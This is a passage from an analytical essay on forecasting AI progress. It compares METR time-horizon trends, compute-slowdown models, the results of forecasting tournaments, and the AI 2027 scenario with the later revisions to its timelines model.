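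METR also added a few tasks that software cannot score. In one, it asked models to design evaluations of AI that METR could use in its own research, and its staff marked the results. None was good enough to use, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to show a trend. The doubling time describes work whose results are easy to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports far shorter horizons for tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave their own models. Some forecasters now extend METR's line with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues built in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025) by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

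### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up recently, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40.

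Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, already half of her median forecast. On 5 March she wrote that the forecast now seemed much too conservative. She was convinced by the number of long tasks the model could solve and by projects outside the benchmark that would take a person weeks or months, such as AI agents writing a C compiler, though she didn't take the 12 hours literally. She guessed that the horizon on tasks like those in METR's benchmark would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

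Cotra's January method was sensible. She started from a published measurement, extended the longest trend available and adjusted the result towards the recent data, but she adjusted it too little. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a year of growth at the 196-day doubling time gives about 19 hours. The 131-day doubling time, from the trend since 2023, gives 37 hours, and the 89-day one gives 93 hours. METR's November report puts the best models at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is closest to the trend since 2023. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the match may be partly luck. The 40-hour figure is near the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well below her guess in March.

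Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning at such lengths. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of work always has to be divided. Cotra suspects that many of these multi-year projects are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. METR already does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and she thinks most very long projects are at least partly collections of smaller tasks too.

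If large projects could be fully divided into 80-hour tasks, an AI that could reliably do such tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies acting as managers and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. How well projects divide affects the target, M\*, that a trend-based forecaster has to pick. Requiring 1,000-hour tasks (about six months of work) instead of 80-hour ones adds 3.6 doublings, which delays the forecast date by 13 months at the current rate and more than two years at the old one. Cotra's colleague Tom has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a team of people takes, which would count only the part of the work that people can't divide.

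### If compute growth slows

METR's chart has no inputs on it, but money and chips paid for every point. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the two axes come together in a short derivation. The time horizon is some function of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

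growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use compute of their own, E. In the standard economic model of ideas that they adopt, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments take constant shares of a lab's compute, both grow at the same rate g, and the two equations combine to

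growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth on a logarithmic scale, where half of fourfold growth a year is twofold. If a lab's compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven. The five doublings that extended the horizon from Opus 4.5's to a month of work in the earlier example would take almost six years instead of three.

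To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes trained by the same methods, so that only compute changes within a family. They estimated horizons mostly from other benchmarks. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the horizons form a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after they corrected for Llama's larger models having no more training data than its smaller ones. The line bends down slightly at the top. They describe the evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

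The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which spending grows at its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | If the trend continues | With OpenAI's projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | Later than at 50% | About 7 years later still |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the remaining progress has to happen after growth slows. It hardly delays a milestone that AI reaches before 2028. For example, if horizons double every 3.6 months, AI could complete a month-long task before 2028, and a slowdown after that date would not delay this milestone.

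The theory doesn't fit the last two years well, though. Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's compute and its time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025, which implies that tenfold growth in horizons would need about tenfold growth in compute. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has recently grown about fourfold a year, and cheaper chips add perhaps another third. Something else has therefore been speeding up progress. Reinforcement learning is one candidate, but the speedup from it may be partly a one-off, because labs at first used very little compute for it and could increase that quickly until it took up a large share of the total.

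AI systems that do research are the other candidate, and the model deliberately leaves them out. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing, so software cannot accelerate its own improvement while the supply of chips stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only if this is a good approximation, or until such a feedback loop begins.

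An appendix relaxes the assumption by letting researchers contribute as well. The result is unchanged if staff and compute grow together, but it changes if AI labour keeps growing while compute growth slows. As an illustration, let λ/β be 1 and let compute and labour matter equally to algorithmic research. If compute growth halves and labour growth holds steady, horizons grow at 63% of their old pace instead of 50%. If labour growth also doubles, they grow at 88% of their old pace, and a seven-month doubling time lengthens only to eight months.

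The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at the lab was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

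Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since speed doubled largely because of more research labour, without compute running out. He still thinks compute could plausibly become the limit later, particularly if many algorithmic advances work only in larger models. Some of the speed-up may also have come from research being easier than expected, as in reinforcement learning, regardless of who did it. If he is right, the delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated are too long for the next few doublings but could still be about right for later ones.

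## Forecasting contests on AI progress

In a forecasting contest, organisers ask the same people about spending, test scores and social effects, whereas someone extending a trend line forecasts one quantity at a time. The organisers decide in advance how they will settle each question, and score everyone once the dates have passed. Readers can then directly compare the errors on inputs, capabilities and effects.

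Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran an early contest of this kind. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of four benchmark scores for 30 June 2022. The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of maths contest problems, but it scored 50.3%. They were also ten points too low on MMLU, a collection of exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and four points too high on recognising images that someone had altered to fool the system. The MATH record was published on the day the forecasts fell due, so the forecasters would have looked much more accurate with a deadline one day earlier. But Steinhardt admits in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. After another year, according to Sarma and colleagues, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' predictions were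 still too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other large risks. They worked in teams on 172 questions, some with answers due within two years and others in 2100, and earned rewards for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much.

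By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred. QuALITY is a reading test with long texts. The last result is a gold-medal score in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high-school students.

| Result that AI reached | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
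|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four results would occur. This overstates how badly they did because it treats the results as independent. All four depended on language models improving quickly, so the forecasts in the table are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. If a single shared cause had determined all four results, the joint chance could have been as high as 2.3%.

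The gold medal also depended partly on the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems solved by Google's and OpenAI's systems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. Five was just enough for gold. One more hard problem would have delayed the milestone, though probably not by long. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems had perfect scores in July 2026.

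The same forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General scepticism about technology would have produced errors in the other direction.

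Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare disasters, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. These questions were easy for the simple rules, but the no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

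### The tournament's forecasts of money and compute

Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's Biological Anchors model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's figures. The last column gives later estimates by Epoch AI.

| Input | Superforecasters, 2022 | Cotra | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 | $50 million in 2022, $400 million by early 2025 |
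| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 1.6 years | 2–3.5 years | 0.75 years |

Part of the gap in the second row arises because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra did only in the third row. Their question covered only image recognition, and they still expected progress at about half the measured speed.

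The forecasters' 2024 spending figure was already too low when they made it, because GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in 2022, according to Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. For 2030, their median forecast was $100 million and their aggressive forecast was $250 million. GPT-4.5's training cost had exceeded both by early 2025.

The teams with low forecasts argued in writing that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that the earlier growth could not last, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. The experts started with much higher figures and lowered them during the discussion. The low forecasts are understandable, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out and OpenAI had not revealed what GPT-4 cost. Someone who knew GPT-4's cost could have extended the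 trend. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 cost about eleven times as much two years later. Another elevenfold rise gives about $540 million for 2024, close to what GPT-4.5 cost.

An error of this size makes a large difference to an input-based forecast. Using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, whereas Cotra assumed every 2.5 years. The tournament's inputs also change the forecast from Epoch AI's Direct Approach. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* finds that the tournament's ranges for growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency do not overlap with those Epoch AI drew from past trends.

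The superforecasters did not believe the model's answer either. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they said 3.75%. The question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. They also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is lower even though the period is longer. One reader of Hadshar's posts objected that the exercise left out the compute requirement, the most important input, and that a requirement he found reasonable would put the median near 2030. The objection is fair, but anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement still needs accurate growth rates.

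Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus made a similar error about compute. In early 2023, its selected professionals expected the largest training run by the end of 2025 to use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the site's wider public expected 6.6 × 10²⁵. The actual figure was about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 17 times the professionals' forecast and 8 times the public's. Both groups also overestimated the speed of the fastest supercomputer on the official list by more than a factor of two. Extending a hardware trend worked poorly there, probably because spending was going into AI companies' own data centres, which rarely appear on that list.

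### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited anyone to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited mostly through its newsletter and the social network X, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their views were much closer to those of the AI safety community than to those of AI researchers in general.

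| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
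| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts look very accurate, but one of them was partly luck. OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the reported FrontierMath record jumped from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this was higher than the earlier forecasters' median for the end of 2025. The people who answered before the announcement were about 30 percentage points too low, and those who answered after it were about 10 points too high. The combined median fell between the two groups and matched the actual result.

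Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained the result, but for revenue only 58% did.

The survey's revenue forecast was its least accurate, and Epoch AI traces the error to two causes. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total in December was about $6.4 billion. Many people then multiplied the starting figure by two or three, while the labs' revenue grew 4.8-fold. If forecasters took the old figure as current, the outdated figure accounts for a factor of 1.36 and underestimated growth for a factor of 1.4, which together make up the whole 1.9-fold error. Someone who had the right starting figure and assumed threefold growth would still have forecast only $19 billion.

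Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many forecasters doubted that a model could devise a new kind of weapon, and they were probably right. But the weapons rating could also rise if a model gave real help to someone with only basic training, and it rose for that reason.

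Forecasters who expected AGI soon were not more accurate than the rest. On the benchmarks, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and the others had a mean of +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so a gap that small could easily be chance. Cotra came third. The AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff, all with short timelines, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and that their worst errors were overestimates on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

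### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest's forecasters were volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and chose the members to represent the people governments would consult. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. They answer new questions every month, and the Institute bases their pay partly on accuracy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

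When the panel first forecast FrontierMath, the best score was 19%. The median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Members of the public predicted 50% in 2030. AI reached 40.7% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasters also gave a score that they thought AI had only a one-in-four chance of exceeding. The median expert's figure for 2030 was 93%, which AI passed more than four years early.

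*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* includes forecasters' written reasons for their low forecasts. One common view was that progress had entered the flat upper part of an S-curve, although AI could then solve fewer than a fifth of the benchmark's problems. A mathematician doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics, which requires creativity. Others thought labs would lose interest in the benchmark.

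Coding forecasts went wrong even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, so a few lucky answers would account for much of the difference.

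In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast for the time horizon at 80% reliability was 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This almost exactly matches the average pace since 2019, a doubling every seven months, which would take the horizon from 1.5 hours in April to 3.45 hours by December. At the rate in METR's latest report, a doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 7.5 hours.

The panel's longer forecast of the same measure already looks too late. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. One model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings beyond that, which would take until early 2027 even at the old rate. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts here, the reverse of 2022. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their view of AI's likely impact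 about twice as much as the experts did, on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society.

The experts underestimated inputs too. They expected annual private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, but it more than doubled in 2025.

### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, joined the panel in August 2025 and checked his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. On FrontierMath, he had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Todd calls himself more bullish than most. His 2030 figure fits that description, but his 2026 figure does not, since the median expert already expected 31% a year earlier. He did better on the 80% time horizon. He had forecast 6 hours for the end of 2026, which looked on track in October.

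Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading labs was $225 billion, the only one of his forecasts he thinks may have been too high. He also expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment yet, and it has had none. People mostly expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the share was 5.7%.

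He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well. The leaders had an advantage because they could see their companies' unreleased models.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He also often put his forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. That was a reasonable hedge. The panel's forecast of the time horizon a year later followed the old trend, which was harder to defend.

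His other mistake, already mentioned, was reading a logarithmic curve as a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every half-year gives 12% after two more years, while doubling every half-year gives 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, so a better rule is to extend the trend in the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved.

On FrontierMath, extrapolating the odds of solving a problem instead of the percentage solved would have removed only about five points of the forecast error. The odds roughly tripled in eight and a half months, from 0.23 in April 2025 (19% solved) to 0.69 in December (40.7%). Another tripling would have given about 67% by September 2026, while a straight line through the same scores gives roughly 62%. The actual score was 94%, a 23-fold rise in the odds since December, so the odds forecast misses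 by about 27 points and the straight line by about 32. Most of the error came from a further acceleration in 2026, which Todd says he gave too little weight.

### Which quantities forecasters missed most

Forecasters made their largest errors on inputs, nearly all of which they underestimated. The tournament's forecast of the largest training run was about 11 times too low after a little over two years, and the Metaculus professionals' forecast of training compute was 17 times too low after about three. Both errors amount to a factor of nearly three per year of lead time. The AI Digest's revenue forecast was 1.9 times too low after one year.

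Benchmark errors are harder to compare with these, because a score can't exceed 100%. Over one year, the AI Digest's forecasters were close on most benchmarks and erred in both directions. Over longer periods, forecasts from the panel and the tournament were nearly always too low. Forecasters had more mixed results on how society would respond, overestimating public concern about technology threefold, slightly underestimating the use of AI at work, and correctly expecting little effect on employment so far.

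Each contest had different participants, so some of these differences reflect who answered. The AI Digest's volunteers followed AI closely, while most superforecasters were generalists. But the same volunteers were right about benchmarks and wrong about revenue, so differences between the groups can't fully explain the pattern.

### From short-run accuracy to long-run dates

The evidence comes from a few dozen questions over about four years, and one cause, the unexpectedly fast growth of language models, affected the outcomes of most of the AI questions. If investment had collapsed in 2023, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic on almost everything. Benchmark results are also the easiest part of AI progress to judge. For questions about broader effects, even the forecasters' answers can be hard to report. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing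 LEAP*, for example, the panel had to predict which scenario of AI progress its members would say they were living in by 2030, and the Institute later revised its account of the answers.

Short-run scores have not yet identified whose long-run forecasts to trust, though organisers hoped they would. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risks by 2100 was close to zero. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey, the benchmark forecasts were accurate and the median date for human-level AI was 2030. The project remarks that this would naively suggest the field is on track for 2030. That inference is weak because people who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well.

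The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave about 21% for 2050, whereas Metaculus forecasters at the same time in 2022 gave a 50% chance of a strong form of AGI by 2040.

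## AI 2027 and the models that followed it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is one connected story about the future, with enough dates and numbers that readers could check it later, whereas a forecasting contest splits the future into separate questions. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and by then led the AI Futures Project. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that people often talked about an AI takeover without working through what one would look like.

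AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company's AI takes over all its coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) by the end of that year. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for full coding automation was 2030.

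The forecast behind AI 2027 combines resource inputs and capability milestones. It uses benchmark trends to estimate when AI will reach a capability milestone, then adjusts that date for growth in compute and for AI's own contribution to research.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The milestone was the "superhuman coder", an AI that could match the whole programming staff of an AI company if every programmer were as good as the company's best, worked 30 times as fast and came in 30 copies. AI 2027 forecast its arrival date in two ways.

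One was to extend METR's time horizon at 80% reliability until it reached a length they judged sufficient. They were unsure whether each doubling would keep taking the same time. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r less than the one before, n doublings take

d × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

months. However large n becomes, the total stays below d/r. With a first doubling of four months and r at 10%, the horizon would pass any length at all, even a million years, within 40 months. The table uses those illustrative figures to date a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

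| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 38 months | 25 months |
| 1 second | 19.2 | 77 months | 35 months |

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the 2025 model with median settings forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in September 2028 if doublings kept a steady pace and in January 2027 if they sped up.

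The other method, called benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that the AI Digest survey also used. The forecasters estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then listed what would still separate that AI from a superhuman coder, such as handling much larger codebases or working without quick feedback. They estimated how long each gap would take to close at the ordinary pace of research, added the times, and shortened the total to account for AI speeding up the research. If the gaps came to 18 months and AI made research 1.5 times as fast on average, the superhuman coder would arrive 12 months after saturation.

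Only the starting point of this method rests on a measured trend. Nobody had a test for progress across the gaps, so the time needed to cross each one was a judgement, much like a survey respondent's. Any gap missing from the list added no time to the forecast.

### Criticism of the curves

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique in mid-2025 arguing that data barely constrained the model's curves. Many quite different curves fit METR's measurements and reach the milestone at very different dates.

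In the table above, if doublings get faster, a starting horizon 900 times shorter delays the date by only ten months. The forecast then depends almost entirely on d and r, and very little on the measured horizon it is supposed to extend. METR's data gave a reasonable estimate of d but very little information about r.

Defenders of the model replied that everyone knew other curves would fit, and that AI progress has followed neat curves remarkably often so far. The model's assumption of faster doublings also had a theoretical basis. Eventually some AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, and its horizon will then be infinite, so the trend has to shoot upwards at some point. This is a fair argument about the eventual shape of the curve, but it doesn't show when the trend will speed up.

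They conceded more on the details. The 2025 model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, an assumption they say they had not noticed making. It also had a bug in how it estimated AI's help with research between the present and the milestone, and a time-horizon graph they had shared contained an error. Lifland had already distrusted the model enough to put his own median at 2030 when it gave December 2028, and he later said he was glad he had.

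### The AI Futures Model

In the group's December 2025 model, the time-horizon trend is a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. The speed at which researchers improve algorithms depends on the compute for running experiments, the labour for writing code, and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste, and these in turn speed up further algorithmic improvements.

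This structure resembles that of Davidson's takeoff model, but Davidson based the compute requirement on the brain, while the AI Futures Project bases it on a milestone called the Automated Coder. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Forecasters choose the time horizon that such an AI would need, then use the past relationship between horizons and effective compute to estimate the compute required.

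As a rough example, suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and horizons double every four months, so each order of magnitude of compute brings three doublings. The best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, it is 9.3 doublings away and requires 3.1 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in May. At tenfold growth, developers reach that level in mid-2029. At threefold growth they need six and a half years, a delay that extending METR's trend by calendar date would miss.

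After the Automated Coder comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. At that point the company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best researchers and no AI. Progress after that depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. In the 2025 model each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so research speed would grow without bound in a finite time if physical or intellectual limits didn't stop it. In the December model the median ratio is 1.2 if only research taste improves, so each doubling takes longer than the last. But doublings still get faster in 38% of its simulations, and growing compute adds to the speed in all of them.

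The group warns that only some of the model's settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecast still depends as much on the shape of the time-horizon curve as titotal had complained. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecast an Automated Coder in 2029 if the curve bends upwards and in 2034 if the doubling time stays constant. It forecast 2030 if the doubling time stays constant at about four months, the faster pace seen since 2024.

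### Why the date moved back

With Lifland's median settings, the December model gave a superhuman coder in December 2031. The 2025 model gave a date three and a quarter years earlier with steady doublings and almost five years earlier with faster ones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the larger difference.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
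| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

New evidence about capabilities explains little of the delay. About 0.6 years of it came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changing the model's structure and fixing mistakes, so a forecaster working from the same data in April 2025 could have predicted the later date.

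The largest change was to account for ideas getting harder to find as a field advances. The 2025 model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, the growth rate of software efficiency would double permanently. In the revised model, a one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, and sustaining a higher rate requires effort that keeps growing faster, as in the equations that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns. The revision also lowered the estimates of how much AI would help in the years just before full coding automation. The bug accounts for about half of that reduction, and an over-optimistic method of interpolating between the two dates accounts for the rest.

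Both main authors then made their personal forecasts later than their model's. Kokotajlo added a year for the Automated Coder, which made his median 2030, though he said his intuition was that it was less than five years away. Lifland moved his forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

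### Grading the scenario

A detailed scenario can be checked sooner than a median date because it includes near-term predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, found that nearly everything the scenario had placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. That is about five months of predicted progress in six months, or 83% of the predicted pace, though the check's author noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

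Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario more severely in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65, though individual measures varied widely.

| Measure | In the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
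| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the 2025 model | 1.04 times the pace |
| 80% time horizon | Path on the faulty graph | 0.66 times the pace |

The two time-horizon rows use the same measurements, so the error on the published graph was large enough to turn an on-schedule prediction into one that was about 50% too fast.

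The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the measures within each category and then averaged the categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse indicators, but the range is a fair sign of how uncertain the 65% is. One critic pointed out that AI's speed-up of research, which drives the second half of the scenario, had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the group's own estimate. The group had meanwhile lowered its estimate of that speed-up for early 2025, so the scenario had in effect started too high.

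At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures included, and AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The least accurate quantitative prediction was for public concern about AI, as measured by one survey. The mid-2026 chapter also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power; the authors saw no sign of that. They had predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, and the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months.

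### Replacing the time horizon

METR's revised tasks and three strong new models shortened the forecasts in April. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median forecast for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030.

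Kokotajlo had no measurement behind either the three-year or the one-year requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They therefore added two other ways to set the compute requirement, which they call anchors, and each author chose weights for the three. Each author gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers.

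Uplift has a natural endpoint that time horizons lack. The simplest version of the method extends uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings.

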